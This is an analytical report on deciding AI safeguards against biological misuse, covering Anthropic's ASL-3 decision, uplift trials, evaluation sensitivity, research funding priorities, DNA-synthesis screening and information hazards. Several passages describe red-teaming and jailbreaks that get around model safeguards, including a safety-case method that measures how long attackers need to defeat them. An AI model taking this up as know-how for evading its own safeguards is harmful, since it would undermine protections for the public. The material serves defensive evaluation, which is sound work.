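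As models improve, the probability that they have the dangerous capability rises, and the same test loses its value for this decision. At 50%, one negative result would not justify removing the safeguard, but two with independent errors would, since they would lower the probability to 0.4%. Anthropic says it may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concludes that Opus 4 has not passed the threshold.

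Tests become valuable again when the developer considers the next level of safeguards. For ASL-4, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on harder tasks, such as computational biology and questions about engineering biological systems. The model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, and expert red-teaming suggested that it was unlikely to give experts substantial help with new weapons. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-4 safeguards with some confidence, though it could not rule out ASL-3 that same month.

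The "cannot rule out" rule also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because a developer without good tests must bear the cost of safeguards. If developers could instead leave safeguards out until someone proved that a model was dangerous, poor tests would save them money. But under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer can still save money by accepting weak evidence as enough to rule a risk out, so the rule works only if someone checks the standard of proof.

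### What the biological evaluations could support

On 13 June 2025, soon after Anthropic's decision, the research organisation Epoch AI published Ho and Berg's review of developers' biological evaluations. By their count, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run biological evaluations.

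One analysis concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are compatible because the tests showed that serious uplift was plausible, which is enough to justify activation under a rule that applies when the risk cannot be ruled out.

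Outsiders could not easily check the evaluations that were not public benchmarks. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, but Ho and Berg noticed that some of the omitted details, such as the range of possible scores, seemed unlikely to help an attacker. They also pointed out that developers have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, and suggested that readers might trust third-party evaluations more.

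Anthropic had decided that its uplift trial would indicate significant additional risk if the AI group scored at least 5 times as high as the internet group. Because the internet group scored 25%, the AI group would have needed 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a raw uplift of at least 0.8, which would have required a score of 105% if it means a rise of 80 percentage points. Unless scores could exceed 100%, the trial could therefore clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show significant additional risk by either standard. Its result could change the decision of a developer that would add safeguards whenever there was doubt, but not that of a developer that waited for proof of danger.

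### How far experts say results would move them

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives more direct evidence of how informative experts consider evaluations. In this 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. It then asked how their estimates would change under thirteen hypothetical AI evaluation results.

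In one of these results, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which raised the median expert's estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. A person who gave both estimates would be treating the result as evidence for an epidemic with a likelihood ratio of about 5. That is only slightly stronger than a positive result on the 80/20 test, though that test concerned uplift, not epidemic risk.

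Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the virology comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team in April 2025. So the test was very informative about what AI could do, at least relative to what experts had assumed.

If people had updated as the survey implies, later risk estimates should have been much closer to 1.5%, but the median was still 0.3% in the first round of the survey that Parry and colleagues began after August 2025. The respondents were mostly different kinds of specialists and forecasters, and some may not have known about o3's score. But the question they answered covered a wider range of outbreaks, including any that did $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have raised the estimate. People may say that a hypothetical result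 would change their estimates more than the real one does.

Even a fivefold change is small compared with how much forecasters disagree. In that first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

The experts were also fairly optimistic about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if a package of safeguards was also in place. The package would therefore remove about 90% of the increase above the baseline. It included protections against jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals), keeping the most capable models closed, and a legal requirement for companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The estimate is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much a developer could achieve on its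 own.

These medians can give a rough idea of how low a decision threshold should be. Suppose the package costs $1 billion a year, like the hypothetical safeguard discussed earlier, so it must prevent about 114 deaths a year to break even. If AI had the capability in question, the package would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% and prevent 850 expected deaths a year, counting each epidemic at the minimum of 100,000 deaths. It would then be worth adopting if the probability that AI had the capability was above 13%. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, Righetti's central figure, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A "cannot rule out" rule fits the lower threshold much better, so it reflects a view about how deadly an epidemic would be, even though the developer never states one.

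### Waiting for a trial

Anthropic says that as models approach its thresholds, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed them. Test results are most valuable when they take longest to get, so what a developer does while waiting for them matters a great deal.

In this invented example, a trial takes six months, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model gives serious uplift. If it does, the model causes 10 units of harm a month unless a safeguard prevents it. The safeguard costs 0.5 units a month, and the model is worth 8 units a month to its users. The table shows the loss from each policy compared with knowing the trial's result from the start.

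| While waiting | Monthly loss if the uplift is serious | Monthly loss if it isn't | Expected loss over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the model back | 7.5 | 8 | 47 |
| Release it without the safeguard | 9.5 | 0 | 17 |
| Release it with the safeguard | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Anthropic released Opus 4 with the safeguard, which is by far the best policy here. The Active Site trial did not start until the summer of 2025, so a developer that insisted on such evidence in May would have had to wait months.

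The example assumes that the safeguard works perfectly, but no real safeguard does. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Outside testers found a small number of ways around the protections that might have been effective, and Anthropic says it identified fixes. Still, with the example's numbers, holding the model back would be better only if the harm that got past the safeguard exceeded 25 a month when the uplift was serious.

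Applying safeguards too early also has drawbacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests, although it had reduced such errors and could exempt vetted users. But early use also gives a developer practice, a benefit the table leaves out. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them by using them. A developer that waits until a trial proves the danger would first use its safeguards when failures matter most.

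The harm from applying security controls too late can be irreversible. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard includes more than 100 controls to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone with the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. After a failure, a developer can improve the classifiers that block harmful requests, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The case for acting before the evidence is complete is therefore stronger for security than for refusals.

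The trial can still be useful after release. If the model in the example stays in use for a year, a perfect trial that ends after six months would let the developer drop an unnecessary safeguard for the remaining six, which is worth about 2 on average. If a new model replaces it after six months, the result comes too late to save anything on the old model and is useful only as evidence about the new one.

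### Testing effort and early detection

If tests are most valuable near a threshold, developers need to have them ready before a model reaches it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how the amount and placement of testing affect the chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold.

One model of dangerous capability testing puts all dangerous capabilities on a single scale, y, and orders the tests by the level of danger they can detect. An AI system whose true level is yₜ never triggers a test for a level above yₜ, so there are no false alarms. Tests for levels below yₜ may or may not reveal what the system can do. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level y. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it is a lower bound on the true danger.

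The chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold y* is then:

P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of detection is 1 − exp(−k(yₜ − y*)). Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level count, because success on an easier test does not show that the system has crossed the threshold. Detection therefore becomes more likely as the system moves further past the threshold, as long as tests exist for those higher levels.

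Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5, and assume that danger rises by one unit per time step. Their results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing. The lags in the table are averages over cases where the evaluator eventually detects that danger has crossed the threshold.

| | Strong testing | Weak testing |
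|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity at every level: chance of never detecting the crossing | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| Same sensitivity at every level: average lag | 0.5 steps | 1.5 steps |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6: chance of never detecting the crossing | About 10% | 40% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6: average lag | Just under 0.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

Running out of difficult tests harms detection more when testing was already weak. The average detection lag hardly reflects this, and even falls, because it excludes crossings that the evaluator never detects. If the threshold lies in the region with few tests, the evaluator has a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing, even with strong testing elsewhere.

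If almost all the tests are above level 6, the evaluator will probably still detect the crossing, but about one step later than if the tests were spread evenly. Until then, its estimates are far too low, so it gets little warning and may not have safeguards ready. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for more severe capabilities. They also warn against starting late, because the evaluator would then have to build the same tests in less time and with less idea of how fast danger is rising.

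Competition can produce the same failure gradually. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first but spend less on new ones as commercial pressure grows. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and then the error jumps just after AI systems cross the threshold. A record of accurate estimates would be falsely reassuring, because it would come from tests too limited to measure the newest systems.

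Developers can also use the model to judge when they can rule out a risk. If an AI system is two units past the threshold, weak testing would miss this 37% of the time and strong testing about 2% of the time. Finding no dangerous capability would therefore be only weak evidence of safety unless the testing was strong, although the published results might look the same either way.

A developer would need to know r(y) to use these formulas on real systems. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out the sensitivities implied by published evaluations from METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation. They describe their numbers as purely illustrative and doubt that their stronger assumptions hold in practice. Real capabilities may not fit on one scale, and real tests can give false alarms. The model also leaves out the harm AI systems cause and the cost of safeguards, so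 a developer can use it to estimate how much earlier they would detect a crossing, but not how much the earlier warning would be worth.

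## Where further research would reduce uncertainty most

Funders should prioritize the studies that would remove the most decision-relevant uncertainty for their cost. Intent and severity have the widest intervals in Righetti's model, but they are poor targets for research if no feasible study could narrow those intervals.

### An allocation rule

A funder can get a rough ranking of studies from three numbers:

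Priority = share of log variance × fraction a feasible study could remove / cost

The funder then has to check whether any likely result would change a decision. The table applies the first two terms to the shares calculated earlier for science graduates. The removable fractions are invented.

| Factor | Share of log variance | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Fraction removed | Points of total log variance removed |
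|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 21% | Low | 70% | 15 |
| Intent | 33% | Low | 10% | 3 |
| Severity | 33% | High | 10% | 3 |

On these assumptions, the laboratory study narrows the interval for total risk from 3.5 orders of magnitude to 3.2, and either of the others narrows it to 3.4. Intent research would match the laboratory study if it could remove about 45% of the uncertainty about intent, which means narrowing the interval for intent from 2 orders to about 1.5. The assumption that the laboratory study removes 70% of the uncertainty about laboratory success is optimistic. If real attackers might succeed three times as often as trial participants, or a third as often, even a very large trial could hardly remove more.

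Dividing by cost can reverse the ranking. Suppose the trial costs $5 million and a study of past plots costs $500,000. The trial removes 3 points per million dollars, and the study of plots removes almost 7. The study ranks higher as long as it costs less than about $1.1 million. But five such studies wouldn't remove 15 points, because the second would mostly cover the same cases as the first. A funder with $5.5 million should probably fund both the trial and one study of plots.

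The ranking also depends on which attackers the funder is worried about. For people with laboratory doctorates, Righetti's interval for laboratory success is only one order of magnitude wide, so laboratory success's share of the uncertainty falls to about 10% and intent's rises to 38%. Research on intent would then match the trial by removing only about 18% of the uncertainty about intent. This group accounts for most of the risk without AI, and Righetti attributes the width of his overall estimate mainly to the group's intent and to the small chance of an extremely deadly epidemic. A funder interested in what AI adds for novices should rely more on the first ranking.

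The last step, checking whether the research could change the decision, matters more than is apparent from the formula. In the earlier case, a developer expects its model to add $10 billion of harm a year and could prevent this only by withholding the model, at a cost of $50 billion. The developer therefore releases the model, and an intent study would change that decision only if it raised the estimate of intent at least fivefold.

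| Fraction of uncertainty about intent removed | Chance that the study changes the choice | Value to this decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 17,000 | About $300,000 a year |
| 50% | About 1 in 60 | About $440 million a year |

The second study removes five times as much variance as the first but is worth more than a thousand times as much, because the first almost never moves the estimate far enough to change a decision. The exact values depend heavily on the assumption that intent has a lognormal distribution, but a funder that ranked studies by variance reduction alone would still greatly overrate the first.

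### Trials with current models

The Active Site trial tested its tasks separately over eight weeks. Righetti's threshold uses a trial in which science graduates would have three months to complete the whole laboratory process. Running this trial with current models would show how often people complete the full process, so analysts would no longer have to multiply estimates for single tasks. The obstacles are the cost, which SecureBio puts in the millions of dollars, and the shortage of experienced staff that METR describes.

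Researchers could answer a narrower question sooner with a smaller trial. If almost nobody succeeds without AI, they can leave out the internet-only group and test only whether people with the newest model succeed. Suppose none of 30 novices does. This would happen only 4% of the time if the true success rate were 10%, so the researchers would have good evidence against an uplift that large. One or two successes would be inconclusive and would justify a full trial. This design fails if success without AI is common, because the researchers could not tell how many successes were due to the model.

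### Validating benchmarks against trials

A trial is worth more if researchers also use it to find out which benchmark scores predict uplift. Suppose a $5 million trial removes 15 points of log variance for one model but provides no information about its successors. Repeating it for five successive models would cost $25 million. If the developer instead spent $1 million validating a benchmark against the first trial, that would remove as much variance per dollar as the trial did, provided the benchmark kept at least 5% of the trial's information for each of the four later models. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a benchmark at no more than hundreds of thousands of dollars, so validation looks like good value even if the benchmark keeps only a small share of the trial's information.

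A single trial may not be enough to show whether uplift rises and falls with evaluation scores, because that requires comparing several models of different ability. Researchers could make the comparison within one trial by giving an older model to one group and a newer one to another, though each group would then be smaller. Putting questions from old transcripts to new models, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, costs even less, but it tests only the models' advice and not what novices would do with it.

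Cyber misuse may be a better place to try validation first, since participants need computers and a practice network instead of a laboratory. In the models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI helps most with three of the fourteen attack tactics in the standard catalogue, although the size of the help varies a lot within each. A benchmark designer shouldn't automatically choose those three, because the tactic with the most uplift is not necessarily the one whose uplift is most uncertain.

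### Research on intent

Righetti thinks government agencies have more ways to narrow intent than outside researchers do, and his own sources show why.

One database contains 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half seem to have had science degrees. A colleague of Righetti's reviewed past plots and judged that roughly two science graduates might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. Two cases in 30 years is a rate of about 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year.

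With only two cases, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by about 1.25 orders of magnitude. This accounts for about 40% of the log variance in Righetti's interval for intent, which spans two orders of magnitude. The rest must come mostly from uncertainty about how many cases are missing from the public record and which known cases are comparable. Another researcher reading the same newspapers and court records could do little to reduce the uncertainty about missing cases.

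An official with access to police and intelligence files could narrow the estimate of intent much further. American state and local police have no duty to report every ideologically motivated crime they handle themselves, so their files may hold cases that no public database includes. If a government review found 12 comparable cases, and the true number could be up to three times higher or lower, the interval for intent would shrink to about one order of magnitude. That would remove about 70% of the uncertainty about intent and 24 points of total log variance, more than the laboratory trial in the table would remove.

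The agency could tell developers whether the rate they assume is much too high or much too low without publishing the cases. That is often all developers need to choose a safeguard. Britain has some of the necessary connections. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a government statement from February 2025, the AI Security Institute works with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the national security community. The institute's announced subjects include biological weapons, but not specifically the number of people who want them.

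Developers also have records of suspicious requests and banned accounts, but these are hard to turn into a rate of serious attempts. Righetti's point estimates imply only two or three such attempts a year worldwide. A developer with 500 million users that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them each year would have 5,000 false alarms and perhaps not one real attacker. Many of the false alarms would come from students, researchers and people testing the model's limits.

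Misuse records may be more useful for measuring changes. A developer could check whether serious requests rise after it releases a more capable model, or after a widely reported study. This would be direct evidence on whether capability affects intent, a question on which Righetti had to rely on an assumption. Cyberattacks are common enough for developers' records to help estimate the rate as well.

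### Measuring severity and lowering it

Unlike the evidence on intent, the evidence on severity is rated as strong by Righetti, because historians and epidemiologists have long studied natural pandemics. But much of the width of his interval for severity reflects chance, which no study can remove.

Research could resolve only the disagreement about the average, which spans about one order of magnitude. Settling it completely would remove just over a quarter of the log variance in his severity interval, or about 9 points of the total, which is less than the 15 points from the laboratory trial.

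Any further research on severity would be most useful if it focused on the worst cases. Epidemics that kill more than 100 million people account for much of the average death toll in the historical data, but the forecasters Righetti surveyed, especially the subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic of that size was far less likely than the historical data imply. Righetti suggests this may be because such a virus would be harder to design deliberately. The disagreement matters for every decision that depends on expected deaths.

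Governments can also fund work that makes epidemics less deadly. In October 2026 Britain announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, mostly in credits for using their models.

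The lab is an independent non-profit organisation, according to the government's description, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Neither task measures uplift or intent, so the lab will probably do little at first to narrow the risk estimates. But if its work halved the deaths from an epidemic, it would halve both total risk and AI-added risk, even if both remained as uncertain as before.

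The same announcement included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute's testing and research, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models. At SecureBio's prices, a tenth of the £120 million would pay for at least one large uplift trial.

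### Tests of DNA-synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests and customers, and this screening is one of the obstacles in Righetti's operational success factor. He suggests that authorised red-teaming could establish how well it works in practice. The experts he surveyed disagreed about how many science graduates could get past this obstacle even if screening stayed voluntary. The median estimate was only about 10%, but a large group thought the figure was far higher, and some of them cited private tests.

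Operational success accounts for only 6% of the log variance for science graduates, so even a perfect test of screening would remove less of the variance than a mediocre laboratory trial. Screening is still worth testing because any weaknesses found can be fixed. If better screening halved operational success, it would also halve the harm from each point of AI uplift. A developer that would withhold a model at five points of uplift could then raise that threshold to ten.

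New US rules make such tests more useful. On 5 November 2026 the United States published a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and similar molecules. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and desktop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. This was previously voluntary. The government will phase in the requirement over 340 days, until about October 2027.

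The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to implement the policy, although Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that it was unclear whether the money would arrive. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a programme the agency already had on the subject, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends basing enforceable rules on NIST's benchmarks for what screening systems can do. If NIST tested the same suppliers before and after the deadline, it could estimate how much the policy had improved screening and use the results to decide which suppliers to approve.

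The policy doesn't cover people without federal funding, who probably include most would-be attackers. They will face stricter checks only if gene-synthesis companies apply the new standard to everyone. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap. A Senate bill from January 2026 would do so by requiring all gene-synthesis companies to screen. The bill would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins thinks American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign companies want access to the American market.

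Some suppliers also want the law to require screening. Gammack, an executive at one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. He has an interest in competitors bearing the same costs, but the incentive he describes is real. He also expects AI to make screening against lists of known sequences less effective.

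A test of today's DNA screening may not stay valid for long. Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, from 13 October, a federal standard was due to assess sequences by what they do rather than by how closely they resemble listed sequences. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued the promised guidance.

### Tests of AI safeguards

An uplift trial usually measures what a model can do without safeguards. A developer that has added safeguards also needs to know how much of the uplift remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could find this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

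Specialists in the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team to get answers to them despite the safeguards. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time. A separate team estimates how long it takes to replace a banned account, and the developer adds that time to the red team's results. The output is E(r), the extra time an attacker needs to get r requests answered.

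Clymer and colleagues then calculate the risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. Safeguards change p(t) by slowing attackers down. If an attacker with unrestricted access needs time t and r requests to reach a given chance of success, an attacker facing the safeguards needs time t + E(r) to reach the same chance. AI-added risk is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model.

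In an invented example, the work needed for an attack takes 12 months without AI and three months with unrestricted AI, and anyone who completes it has a 30% chance of success. Righetti estimates that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so one in three of those who work for a month will work for three months.

| | Months needed | Share who persist | Chance of success | Uplift, in percentage points |
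|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 1/12 | 2.5% | – |
| AI without safeguards | 3 | 1/3 | 10% | 7.5 |
| Safeguards add 1 month | 4 | 1/4 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Safeguards add 3 months | 6 | 1/6 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Safeguards add 9 months | 12 | 1/12 | 2.5% | 0 |

If attackers need three months to get around safeguards, the safeguards still prevent two thirds of the harm that AI would add. The red team's estimate of that time matters a great deal, because the benefit would be half as large if attackers needed only one month.

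Intent and severity cancel out of the two-thirds figure, as they did in the earlier comparison of two safeguards. But the developer needs both to show that the remaining third is below an absolute limit, as the safety case requires.

Developers have to repeat the red-teaming after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses and may share what they find. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers fix their safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. In their simulation, a technique that defeats all the safeguards suddenly appeared. Risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be too slow for an attack that needs only a few days of help, and they leave that case open.

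Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out the effect of AI encouraging people to try and of safeguards deterring them. Developers can compensate with cautious assumptions, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Even so, tests of safeguards are unusually likely to affect a decision, because the developer can act on a bad result the same day.

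### How long the results last

Active Site published the results of its summer 2025 trial in February 2026. A trial's results will probably describe current models for about a year at best, and much of that year may pass before publication. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements.

| Study | What it would measure | Known cost | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-process trial | Uplift from one generation of models | Millions of dollars | About a year |
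| Validated benchmark | An indirect estimate of uplift | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, plus trials | Several generations, if the link holds |
| Review of plots and intelligence | Intent | Unknown | Perhaps ten years |
| Research on past pandemics | Average severity | Unknown | Decades |
| Test of DNA screening | Part of operational success | Unknown | Until the rules or technology change |
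| Red-teaming of safeguards | Share of AI-added harm prevented | Unknown | Weeks or months |

A study that reduces uncertainty only slightly can still reduce it more in total if its results stay useful for longer. If the trial removes 15 points of log variance for one year and the intent study removes 3 points for ten years, the intent study removes about twice as much in total. The two totals are equal after four and a half years. This favours intent research for a government planning a decade ahead, but a developer with a release date next month gets no benefit from the later years.

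Findings about intent can go out of date too. Righetti describes terrorism as coming in waves and cites evidence that media coverage of shootings and suicides leads to imitation. One widely reported attempt could make a ten-year average misleading. Regular updates from an agency that already has the files would probably take little work compared with the first review.

How long a trial stays useful also depends on its result. If novices do much better with a model, they will probably do at least as well with its successor, so the warning stays relevant. A finding of no uplift loses its value as soon as a substantially better model comes out, but the trial's data on how often people succeed without AI and which steps they fail at remain useful. Researchers who record these data carefully can learn more from the next trial.

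### When publishing a result does harm

Even free information can leave people worse off once others react to it. In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of everyone learning in advance whose house would burn down. Nobody could then buy fire insurance, and everyone might have preferred not to know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

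A published uplift trial could increase misuse risk in two ways. Its details might show an attacker which parts of the work a model is good at, or its headline might persuade someone to try an attack. The second effect can be large enough to matter even without the first. In the four-factor example at the start, total risk is 3,000 deaths a year, of which AI adds 2,000. If a published trial led developers to add safeguards that halved the uplift, total risk would fall to 2,000. But if the publicity also increased attempts by 50%, total risk would return to 3,000. Attempts wouldn't have to double to cancel the benefit, because new attackers also add to the risk that exists without AI.

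Telling only the developer would avoid the publicity, but if half of the attackers use a competitor's equally helpful model and the competitor never hears about the result, total risk would fall only to 2,500. Publishing would then be better than the private warning if it increased attempts by less than 25%. Nobody has measured how much such publicity affects attempts, and developers' misuse records could also help with this.

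Righetti left out details behind his estimate of how likely a release is to become an epidemic, and offered to share more with some decision-makers. This is easy to defend, since a discussion of which viruses are most dangerous would help attackers and few ordinary readers need it. But it means outsiders can't check that estimate, which is one of his six factors, and he rates the evidence for it as weak.

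Openness has practical advantages. Because Righetti published the rest of his model, readers can find the inconsistencies in it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes a similar case for publishing exact numbers, which let experts see precisely where they disagree. Researchers who want to validate benchmarks need trial results from several developers. Ho and Berg also worried that developers might underreport what they find, and openness makes that harder.

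Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning if they know the size of the trial, the success rates with their uncertainty intervals, and the threshold the developer set beforehand. They rarely need the participants' conversations with the model, which would help an attacker most. A developer could publish the figures and give the conversations to a government institute or another vetted reviewer.

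Developers should decide what to publish before they see the results. If a company publishes reassuring trials and keeps alarming ones private, readers will eventually treat its silence as a warning. Attackers can draw the same conclusion, so the secrecy protects less than it seems to, while the public record makes models look safer than they are.
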